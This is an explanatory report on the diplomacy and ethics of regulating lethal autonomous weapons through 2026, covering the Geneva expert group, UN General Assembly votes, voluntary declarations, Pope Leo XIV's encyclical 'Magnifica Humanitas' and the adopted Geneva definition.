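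Governments adopted this structure, now called the two-tier approach, but changed which weapons fell into the first tier. In 2022 seven European states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. In the version that has since gained support in Geneva, the first tier prohibits weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and the second places limits and requirements on all others (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

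That first tier would ban little that is not already illegal. The Red Cross would go further and ban autonomous anti-personnel weapons, even those that comply with every existing rule. In its 2026 briefing paper *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complains that the Geneva talks have not dealt with anti-personnel systems. Two governments can therefore both support "the two-tier approach" and still disagree about the weapons that worry campaigners most.

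### Governments in favour of new rules

In 2013, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban. Its reasons may be strategic as well as humanitarian, since Human Rights Watch (2024) names its rival India among the states that have invested heavily in autonomous weapons.

In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to secure meaningful human control over the critical functions of lethal autonomous weapons. When the consensus rule in Geneva blocked negotiations, Austria took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's senior arms control official, told the Arms Control Association that some states seemed intent on keeping the Geneva talks going without letting them become treaty negotiations. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries had already called for urgent negotiations in February 2023.

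The Netherlands helped to write the two-tier paper of 2022 and hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023. Its diplomat Robert in den Bosch has chaired the expert group since 2024. In August 2025 the Netherlands and ten other European states argued in a joint submission that the human involvement the law requires depends on the context.

In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's rolling text. The 42 included France, Germany, Austria and Pakistan but not the Netherlands, perhaps because the chair was Dutch and had to appear neutral. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the number at more than 70 a year later.

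Campaigners also count 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The two figures measure different things, because the 42 states did not specify whether the result should be legally binding. A government could join the 42 and later settle for a political declaration.

### Governments that rely on existing law

Until 2025 the United States opposed a treaty but was active on the issue. In 2023 it submitted draft articles to the expert group with Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. These would have barred weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or meant for attacking civilians, and listed measures to keep other autonomous weapons within the law. The sponsors presented both the prohibitions and the measures as applications of existing humanitarian law.

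Britain shares this view of the law. Its 2022 strategy for AI in defence calls it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, but the government has preferred to set this limit through national policy.

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It considers existing law sufficient and regards the CCW, where it has a veto, as the only proper forum. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in May 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control, but added that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

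Israel has long argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. India has called a binding instrument premature. In 2025, both had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" and questioned whether it would require control at every stage, from design to use. The Austrian newspaper Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) names Israel, India, the United States and Russia as the opponents of binding rules at the November 2026 conference.

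China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 paper, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control. The unacceptable class largely repeats China's narrow 2018 definition, so almost no weapons would fall into it, even though the division resembles a two-tier approach. Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous and notes that the Chinese army is buying prototypes of systems that identify and strike targets.

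Turkey has abstained in each General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons, and its industry makes and exports the Kargu-2. But in 2025 it co-sponsored a broader resolution on military AI, which suggests that it is more opposed to talks that might lead to a treaty than to UN discussion in general.

The two camps are closer than they sound in their speeches. Blanchard and Goussac confidentially interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group and found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely mention in the meetings. The public debate therefore wrongly appears to be a choice between negotiating a treaty and doing nothing.

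### The 2023 appeal and the Vienna conference

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to agree on a treaty by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of human beings a moral line the world must not cross. They also wanted to prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects and limit the rest, so their appeal closely followed the Red Cross proposal.

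The deadline was not binding, but it matched the diplomatic calendar. In November 2023 the CCW states told the expert group to finish its work by the end of 2026, when they would also hold a review conference. By August 2026 the text was still incomplete, and the two leaders repeated their call, warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Irish Times, 2026).

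Austria tried to build support for a treaty with a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, which drew delegates from more than 140 countries. Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg compared the situation to the one that faced J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. Delegates did not negotiate a text. Austria published a chair's summary that called for urgent work towards a legal instrument, and states could choose to associate themselves with the summary. The meeting kept attention on the subject but gave the states that could block a treaty in Geneva no reason to change their position.

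### The votes in the General Assembly

Austria has sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the votes record governments' positions.

| Vote in the full Assembly | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
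| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2023 resolution asked Guterres to collect governments' views, and 73 states sent theirs. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records the United States, Britain, Pakistan and the Netherlands voting in favour and China, Israel and Turkey abstaining. Russia complained before the committee vote that the text would undermine the CCW, according to the UN summary of that meeting.

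The 2024 resolution went a little further, arranging two days of informal talks in New York (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). Support rose by 14 votes, mostly because more states took part. The number of members not voting fell from 26 in 2023 to nine in 2024.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) also records a less noticed shift away from support. Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all voted yes in 2023 but abstained in 2024. Ukraine was at war with Russia, and the other five border Russia or Ukraine. All six may have been reluctant to support a process that could restrict weapons they might need. India, by contrast, moved from voting no to abstaining.

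Ninety-six states attended the New York talks in May 2025. Many welcomed the chance to discuss police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups, but most still regarded the CCW as the best forum for the time being.

The largest change came in December 2025, when the United States voted against the resolution after supporting the first two. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists India neither among the opponents nor among the abstentions, so India either voted yes or did not vote. Of the six eastern European states that had abstained, only Poland abstained again.

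The resolution's wording doesn't explain the American reversal very well. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asks CCW states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and it notes Guterres's call for a binding two-tier treaty without endorsing it. Unlike the 2024 text, it arranges no further meetings. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli votes partly to objections to the text and partly to the change of administration in Washington and international tensions.

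On the same day, the United States also opposed the broader resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange three days of informal exchanges. That suggests it is averse to UN work on AI in general. In September 2025, American diplomats had told the Security Council that global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states voted in favour in 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That figure is probably from the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes some weeks before the full Assembly. In the committee's vote the year before, 156 states were in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), so the American vote had evidently not led to a wider loss of support.

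### Three disputed terms in Geneva in 2025

Meanwhile, the expert group spent ten days in 2025 going through the rolling text. Three arguments about wording had large consequences.

China, India, Israel, Russia, the United States and several others wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons because the group's mandate contains it. Most states wanted to drop it, arguing that lethality depends on how people use a weapon and that the word could exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. The chair kept the word but added, at the Red Cross's suggestion, that a weapon still counts if it can be used without causing deaths.

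India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. They feared that without the word "identify", it might include ordinary guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand and others answered that selecting a target already involves identifying it.

*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a campaign group's account of the September session, explains that the verb caused trouble because delegations read it differently. Some took it to mean recognising an object that fits a target profile, while others took it to mean drawing up the profile. The second reading would exempt the Harpy from regulation, because engineers load its library of signals before launch, and would also exempt nearly every weapon now in service. The chair restored the verb and added a definition.

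Varella suspects that some of the states insisting on the word "lethal" want to prolong the talks or narrow the result, though she accepts that others have sincere technical concerns. Austria warned that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could do lasting damage. The American delegation replied that the group could have both quality and consensus.

Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which combined the campaigners' word, "control", with the American one, "judgment". They disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross maintained that humanitarian law already requires human control and judgment, if only implicitly. The United States held that they are useful for complying with the law but not legally required.

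### The voluntary route

The United States offered an alternative to a treaty in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, launched in February 2023 and revised that November. States that endorse it agree to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states endorsed it. The declaration resembles the Pentagon's directive and does not ban any weapons.

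A declaration has advantages over a treaty. A government can sign it at once without asking its parliament, officials can revise the text as the technology changes, and military powers may accept practices that they would refuse as law. It also covers target-listing software, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out.

Support for the declarations made at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI has weakened. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action at The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the "Pathways to Action", and the United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused. Hiebert dates this text to 2025, but the organisers had postponed the summit from September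 of that year.

Part of the explanation is that the text tried to turn earlier principles into practice, and governments sign general principles more readily than commitments that someone might check. The text drew on an expert commission that wanted human responsibility at every stage of a system's life, a permanent international dialogue, and a ban on AI ever authorising a nuclear strike.

Politics had also changed. A month before the summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to remove bureaucratic barriers to using AI, and President Trump had promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his security strategy. These policies explain why the United States refused to sign, but they hardly explain why some 50 other governments also refused. Some may have been reluctant to sign what Washington had rejected, or to accept limits that their rivals did not. They had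 not necessarily turned against international work on military AI, since 167 states had voted for the UN resolution on it two months earlier, though that resolution only arranged talks.

Within three years, the main sponsor of the voluntary approach had declined to sign the latest text. A government can also leave a treaty, but it normally has to give notice and explain why.

### Whether existing law is enough

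States that oppose a treaty point out that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate attacks, whatever technology is used. Even Austria's 2025 resolution says that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. On this view, diplomats should clarify how the existing rules apply, because new rules written too early could outlaw a machine that would have spared civilians.

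They add that a treaty would restrict only the states willing to obey it. Russia would probably stay out, and a state that joined could cheat, because the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be a few software permissions. The history of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines supports this argument to some extent. Russia never joined it, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave, saying that the restriction was too dangerous with Russia as a neighbour.

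Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law leaves the decisive questions open. It does not specify whether a person must be able to stop an attack, how long or how widely a weapon may search, or whether a machine may select people as targets. The 2025 disagreement supports them, since Austria and the United States read the same law and reached opposite conclusions about whether it requires human control. Further clarification could in theory settle this, but states had been trying to clarify the law since 2014.

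The point about scrupulous states is weaker than it seems, since it applies equally to the existing law of war, which nobody proposes to abandon because some armies break it. Treaties can also influence states that don't join them. The United States never joined the ban on antipersonnel mines but hardly used them after 1991, although it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Many companies that make drone components are in countries that might join a treaty on autonomous weapons, so it could slow the spread of these weapons to armed groups.

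Verification is a more serious difficulty, and it affects the two tiers differently. An inspector could hardly prove that a drone cannot choose its own target. But after a munition has been used, investigators can sometimes establish from wreckage, flight records and the maker's brochures that it searched a town for six hours, or that it was built to recognise people. Rules about use would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on possession, though only after the harm had been done.

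What states would give up under a treaty also depends on what it forbids. A ban on every weapon that selects its own target would strip ships of their automatic defenses against missiles and give a real advantage to an enemy who ignored it. A narrower ban, only on machines that target people, would still allow defensive guns, munitions that home in on radar, and the Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after a pilot has chosen the target. But it would put an army at a disadvantage on a front where jamming cuts the link before a pilot can find enemy infantry, and states that expect to fight in those conditions have the strongest reason to refuse it.

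## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and the response to it, 2026

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, issued the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") in May 2026, six months before the CCW states were due to hold their review conference in Geneva. Leo XIV (2026) rules that nobody may leave the decision to kill to a machine. He also asks for limits on how armies use AI when a person still gives the order, a demand Francis had only implied.

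An encyclical is a papal teaching letter. Popes once addressed encyclicals to bishops but now also write them for all Catholics and the wider public, as the Daily Caller News Foundation explains. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory*, a Catholic critique, notes that an encyclical is not an infallible definition of doctrine. Catholics should receive it with reverence, but those with concerns have a right and even a duty to voice them. An encyclical carries more weight than a speech to a summit, though it does not bind governments.

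Leo signed the letter on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, and presented it at the Vatican on 25 May. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation while his company was fighting the Pentagon in court. According to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026), Leo, the first pope from the United States, had already clashed with the White House over the Iran war and the use of religion to justify it.

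### The case against artificial moral agents

Leo rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents", machines that could judge right and wrong in place of people. He argues in paragraph 198, which the USCCB quotes in a background paper, that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". In paragraph 99 he writes that artificial intelligences have no experiences and no body, do not feel joy or pain, and do not know from the inside what love, friendship or responsibility mean.

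Put together, the two paragraphs give this argument:

1. Judging whether to kill someone takes conscience, a willingness to answer for the act, and an awareness that the other is a person.
2. A machine calculates, and has no inner life from which any of these could come.
3. It therefore cannot make the judgement, however good its results are.
4. So it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems".

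In 2015 the Holy See's diplomats had also claimed that no program could interpret a rule sensibly, and better software has since weakened that claim. Leo's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a weapon that always recognised a man carrying a wounded child would still have no conscience. But because his argument holds however well the weapon performs, it is no assurance to a family living next to a target, who may care more about the results.

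Someone who thinks a future machine could have experiences will reject the second step. The first step condemns more than Leo's conclusion does, including some killings that humans authorise, because an officer who confirms only that a target is male has not recognised anyone as a person either.

Leo uses the word "irreversible", which is not in Francis's sentence about machines and human life. The word extends the rule to decisions that do not kill, such as blinding someone. It also gives the rule a more practical justification, because nobody can correct a strike on the wrong house, whereas a prisoner can appeal against a mistaken refusal of parole. Taken literally, the word is too broad, since it also covers shooting down a missile. Leo presumably means irreversible harm to people.

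In the same paragraph Leo writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". This does not answer Arkin's case for ethical machines, because robots might fight more lawfully than soldiers even in a war that nobody should have started. The sentence works better as a warning to governments, which may find a war easier to defend if they can call its targeting precise. The USCCB paper raises a similar concern that AI lowers the threshold for war.

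### Three criteria, applied to three systems

Leo judges military AI by three criteria. People must remain responsible for what it does, they must have time to exercise judgement, and civilians must be protected.

| Criterion | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Software that lists human targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Clear: the ship's command authorises its use | Clear, if the planners and the commander sign for the mission | Spread over developers, the person who sets the threshold, the officer and the crew |
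| Time for judgement | Enough before the gun is switched on, seconds afterwards | Days before launch, none afterwards | Whatever commanders allow for each name |
| Protection of civilians | Good on an empty sea, poor in a busy strait | Good only if the area stays empty | Depends on the error rate and on who is near the target |

The Phalanx gun does well by Leo's criteria when used against missiles, because missiles have no crew and the captain can consider other shipping before allowing the automatic mode. Against small boats, the operator's lack of time becomes a serious problem, because the people aboard may be fishermen. A navy that accepted the criteria could let the gun fire automatically on missiles but require an order before it fired on a boat.

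The Harpy's planners can deliberate only before launch. Whether that counts as time for judgement depends on how quickly the facts change. A ten-minute search of a closed military area may meet the criteria, but a six-hour search of an inhabited valley fails the second and probably the third.

The second criterion matters most for target lists. It applies even to software like Lavender, which definitions of autonomous weapons leave out. An officer with 20 seconds for each name has the authority to refuse but no time to find a reason to. An army that works this way fails Leo's criterion, even though a person authorises every strike.

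An officer who sees only a name and a score needs the intelligence behind the score and the freedom to say no, not just more time. In October Leo asked for human oversight that is "effective, informed, and responsible" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). To meet the first two conditions, the officer must be able to stop the strike and know enough to see when he should.

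Leo does not set a minimum time, so a commander could insist that 20 seconds is enough. Specifying the checks and letting them determine the pace could make the criterion enforceable. Suppose an officer has to find out why the program chose a man, look for an innocent explanation, and establish who else is in the building. If this takes 15 minutes, twelve officers working eight hours each could review 384 names a day. If the software proposed 1,000, the other 616 would have to wait.

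### Traceable decisions, human control and an international framework

Leo adds three requirements: military decisions that involve AI must be traceable through the chain of command, humans must keep effective control of lethal force, and states must agree on an international framework.

The Minab school strike shows why traceability would be useful. With a proper record, investigators could establish who last confirmed that the building was military, how old the images were, what Maven recommended and who approved the attack. They could then tell whether the officer ignored a warning or never received one. A record that only the army can read does little for the families, but Leo's third requirement could address this if the framework gave somebody outside the army access.

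The second requirement is the hardest to interpret. "Effective" control could mean control at the moment of attack, which would rule out the Harpy, or control in advance, which would allow some Harpy missions. The rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines favours requiring control at the moment of attack when the targets are people.

### A ban or control

These three requirements describe control without naming a type of weapon that states must give up. Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for a ban since 2012, welcomed the encyclical in *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) and presented it as continuing the Church's long-held position.

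The rule in paragraph 198 nevertheless works as a ban on some weapons. If nobody may entrust a lethal decision to a machine, a drone built only to find and kill people on its own has no permissible use. If the drone can also wait for a pilot's approval before it attacks, the rule forbids only its use without that approval. A treaty based on this rule would be much like the Red Cross proposal.

Leo repeats much of what Francis said. Both hold that a machine is not a moral agent, that people must control what it does, and that nobody may reduce a person to data. Leo's additions are mostly practical: time for judgement, traceable decisions, and a rule for the people who use the machine.

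In his address of 30 October, Leo recalled Francis's speech to the G7. According to the official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said Francis taught that nobody should ever entrust (*affidare*) the choice of taking a human life to a machine. But Francis had said that no machine should choose *whether* to take one. Leo's paraphrase moves the prohibition from the machine, which cannot obey it, to the person who relies on the machine.

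The change also affects, perhaps unintentionally, software that could cancel a strike but never start one. Such software might cancel an officer's strike after detecting children in the courtyard. Francis's Italian wording would forbid this, because the machine would be choosing whether people live. Leo's would probably allow it, because holding fire is usually reversible and the officer can look again and attack later. An exception is a crew under attack, for whom a few seconds' delay may be fatal.

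### What "disarming" AI means

At the presentation in May, Leo said conversations with industry leaders had convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed". They included "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, according to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed*.

Leo's call to disarm AI covers more than weapons, however. The word comes from paragraph 110 of the encyclical, more than eighty paragraphs before the discussion of just war. In October Leo said that a person may become a mere piece of data when put on a list or in a border-control database, and the second example has nothing to do with armed conflict. He concluded that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that "for this reason" AI must be disarmed.

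Disarming AI in this sense means stopping people from using it to exercise power over others without anyone judging the individual case. This includes banning autonomous weapons, but also having a border officer read a family's file before turning them away. The breadth of the word is a problem for diplomats, because a government could say that it had disarmed its AI by requiring a signature on every strike. Critics could object to that claim based on the criteria of time and responsibility, but not based on the word alone.

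The other example differs between the Italian and English versions. In Italian, the person is on a list of suspects (*una lista di soggetti sospetti*). In English, the person is on a target list, according to Constantin (2026) in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*. The English wording comes very close to describing Lavender. The Italian could refer to a police database, although it also fits Lavender, which produced a list of suspected fighters.

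### Just war theory and the right of self-defence

The sentence that caused the most controversy is about just war theory, not machines. In paragraph 192, Leo writes that the theory, which people have too often used "to justify any kind of war", is "now outdated". He makes an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He says he is reaffirming this position, and Francis had already written in his 2020 encyclical, *Fratelli tutti*, that it had become very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war.

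The Washington Stand, an American evangelical outlet, interpreted Leo as declaring the whole just war tradition since Augustine obsolete. It replied that the tradition was "not a license to fight" but a framework for making war harder to justify. Stimson (2026) made a similar defence in *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory*, arguing that the theory starts from the idea that a nation's ability to fight does not entitle it to do so, or to fight however it pleases.

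Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* answers that readers have misunderstood the sentence and given it too much attention. It points out that Leo himself uses just war criteria to assess new military technology, and credits the Catholic philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser with the same observation.

The text supports this. In paragraph 197 Leo keeps the principle that armed force is a last resort, which is one of just war theory's main tests for going to war. His criterion of protecting civilians corresponds to the theory's main test for how to fight, so he can hardly have thought either test outdated. Most plausibly, he objects to leaders who treat the theory as a checklist for wars they have already chosen.

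If so, "outdated" was a poor word. *Contra Pope Leo in “Magnifica Humanitas,” Just War Theory Is Not Outdated* (2026), an article in the Christian magazine *Providence*, praises Leo for trying to contribute to Catholic social teaching but calls the result "more confounding than clarifying". That is a fair criticism of his sentence about just war theory. Leaders can abuse the language of self-defence as easily as that of just war, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Showing that Russia's claim was false means asking who attacked whom, whether there was an alternative and whether the response was proportionate, all questions from just war theory.

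Leo's phrase "self-defense in the strictest sense" could also exclude defending others. The Washington Stand cites Augustine's view that rulers sometimes have a duty to protect the innocent when peaceful remedies fail. A country that shot down attack drones heading for a neighbour's city would be defending someone else, and it isn't clear from the sentence whether Leo would object.

Very little of this affects the rule that an army must not entrust lethal decisions to software. Pacifists and people who accept the whole of just war theory can both accept that rule. A right of self-defence also doesn't determine which weapons an army may use, since an aggressor's warship can carry a Phalanx and an invaded country can launch a Harpy.

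The exception makes the case of an invaded country harder, because that country has the best claim to fight but the enemy may be jamming its radio links. Leo's rule would let Ukraine use drones that finish an attack after a pilot has chosen the target, but not drones that find and kill infantry by themselves, even if they would save Ukrainian soldiers. This is consistent with just war thinking, which has always held that a just cause does not permit every means. But Leo is asking people defending their homes to accept a disadvantage, and they could reasonably ask why the machine's lack of conscience matters more than the lives it would save.

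### A Catholic case for military AI

Craig Albert has made a Catholic case for military AI. Catholics who support AI weapons can make such a case without rejecting the encyclical, because they can draw on several of its premises.

A government that is permitted to defend its people has a duty to do so competently. Leo's third criterion is the protection of civilians. If software can tell a school from a barracks more reliably than a tired analyst, a government that refuses to use it exposes children to a danger it could have reduced. People remain morally responsible when they use a machine, as the Vatican had already taught in "Antiqua et Nova". An aggressor will not hold back because scrupulous states do.

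Much of this is compatible with what Leo wrote. In October he said people have a responsibility to guide, change and "when necessary, reject" particular uses of AI, which implies they may keep others. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles involves no decision to kill anyone. Software that compares old target files with new photographs could prevent another Minab. Even a program that proposes targets could meet the three criteria if officers had the time and information to reject its proposals.

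Leo's rule conflicts with protecting civilians when a machine that selects human targets would kill fewer of them. Suppose an army is attacking a town held by a militia. It expects to kill ten civilians if a person approves each strike, and four if it releases autonomous drones. Leo's rule forbids the drones. A critic can answer that six more civilians will die so that an officer can make the moral judgment himself.

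One reply from Catholic moral teaching is that one may not do wrong even to achieve something good. This reply works only if entrusting the decision to the drones is wrong in itself. A defender of the drones would answer, as they would answer Francis, that the commander already exercised her conscience when she released them. The encyclical does not settle that disagreement.

The example also depends on an advantage that nobody has demonstrated. A Catholic who accepts the argument in principle could still follow Leo's rule until better evidence exists. An army can also gain some of the benefit without breaking the rule by letting software warn against strikes or delay them, while a person makes every decision to fire.

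The argument about aggressors is stronger, because it does not depend on the machines being more humane. If an aggressor's drones can keep fighting when jammed and the defender's cannot, the defender may lose the war because of its restraint. Leo's answer has to be the international framework, since rules that bind both sides remove some of the disadvantage, but this answer is only partial while Russia refuses to join.

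### The campaign from July to December 2026

Supporters of arms control took up the encyclical quickly. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026), a sympathetic reading by Maryann Cusimano Love, connects disarming AI with building a "just peace", the goal the World Council of Churches had adopted in 2013. OSV News reported that Nobel laureates inspired by the letter met in Rome on 16 July and signed a declaration calling for a global treaty to keep AI out of nuclear launch systems. Such a treaty would address one of the most lethal and irreversible decisions, but it would not cover conventional weapons.

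On 11 August the Vatican announced "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace. Politics as Preventive Responsibility" as the theme of the pope's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2027. Some reports, including Kathpress' *Leo XIV. mahnt politische Verantwortung im KI-Zeitalter an*, treated the announcement as the message itself. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2027* (2026) explains that Leo wants to draw attention to the moral responsibility of people in public office. The dicastery also wrote that he was appealing for "shared agreements" to safeguard human responsibility and humanitarian principles. These could be anything from a political declaration to a treaty.

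"Preventive" is the stronger word because it makes governments responsible for acting before anyone has proved that a weapon causes a disaster. The Holy See had recommended prevention in Geneva in 2018. Defenders of prevention can answer the usual worry about premature rules by pointing out that armies rarely agree to give up a weapon once they have bought it in large numbers.

Leo spoke about AI at the Vatican on 24 September and was due to speak about it again the next day at UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in Paris (The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026)). There he warned that AI must serve people and not "become an instrument of domination and injustice" (Euronews' *Pope* (2026)).

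Leo made his most specific appeal on 30 October, after the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had brought together researchers and other experts at the Vatican. He encouraged the states meeting in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards *il bando delle armi letali autonome*, the banning of lethal autonomous weapons. Leo's phrase is not limited to the weapons' use, as Francis's call for a ban had been. But "steps towards" a ban is a modest request, which a conference working by consensus could have met by opening negotiations.

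António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric had made a similar request of the same governments in August. In the statement Silverman quotes, they called the conference "the clearest path available" for states to decide to negotiate a binding instrument. Their reasons partly differed from the pope's. They stressed the widening gap between the technology and the law, while Leo stressed that certain decisions belong to people.

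In the October address, Leo also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality, because people who suffer harm might then face "a faceless entity". This reason is more practical than the one the Holy See's diplomats gave in 2017. If a company or an army could blame a wrongful strike on a machine with its own legal standing, the victims could sue the machine but would have nobody who could explain what had happened or repair the harm.

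Leo also called institutions perhaps the most urgent need, which was the main point of Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). He said the world already knows many of the right principles and now needs shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. This would be a large change in war, because states now review their own weapons. Independent oversight of a target list would require an army to show outsiders some of its most closely guarded intelligence. Governments might let an inspector examine the procedures and the time allowed for each name, but few would disclose the names themselves.

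The Holy See's delegates to the CCW could put the pope's request to the other states directly. They could also turn his criteria into treaty language, for instance by proposing a minimum set of checks before an attack on a person.

On 25 November, after the Geneva appeal, Leo called on world powers to end the arms race and pay more attention to the people suffering in wars, and warned of the dangers of digital warfare (Ibrahim, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV urges end to arms race*). On 2 December he received Nobel peace laureates who were meeting in Rome to discuss nuclear threats, the climate and AI. He encouraged them to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace" (Catholic Standard, *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*).

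## The Geneva text of September 2026 and the conference of November 2026

The governments about to meet in Geneva already had an agreed text when Leo XIV appealed to them in October. Their experts had adopted it on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It contains the first description of a lethal autonomous weapon that the parties to the CCW have accepted by consensus. To reach that consensus, the majority gave up several limits that had appeared in the chair's rolling text of 18 December 2025.

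Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, replaced that draft with a new one on 5 June and suggested further changes on 11 August. When the final session opened on 31 August, he told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They were still negotiating on the evening of Friday 4 September, so he proposed to "stop the clock", a fiction diplomats use to continue past a deadline. The report is therefore dated Friday, although the meeting ended early on Saturday.

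### The adopted definition

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon in one sentence, which resembles the December draft but has wording changes in four places.

| December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components | A combination of weapons and other components "operating together" |
| "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
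| Use without loss of life does not exclude a system | The engagement happens "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

**"Operating together."** The legal scholar Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the December wording the station was not part of the weapon. Components can "operate together" much more loosely than that wording required. In a military network, one sensor may find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may confirm what it is, and a third machine may attack it. These roles can change with the circumstances, so Sari concludes that it may not be possible to say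 in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon. The chair had assured delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

This could greatly extend the duty to review new weapons. If a surveillance camera counts as part of a weapon because it could send data to one, a state may have to review the camera under Article 36. Sari thinks it is unclear whether governments intended this. It would be welcome if states reviewed the software that sends data to a weapon, since it is now uncertain whether they have to. But no state could review every sensor that someone might one day connect to a munition.

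Under the "capable of" test, a drone that can switch between waiting for a pilot's approval and attacking alone is an autonomous weapon whichever mode is on. Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch said for the record that the group had considered and rejected tests based on what a system was designed for or mainly does (United Nations transcript of 4 September). A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the definition by advertising such a drone as supervised.

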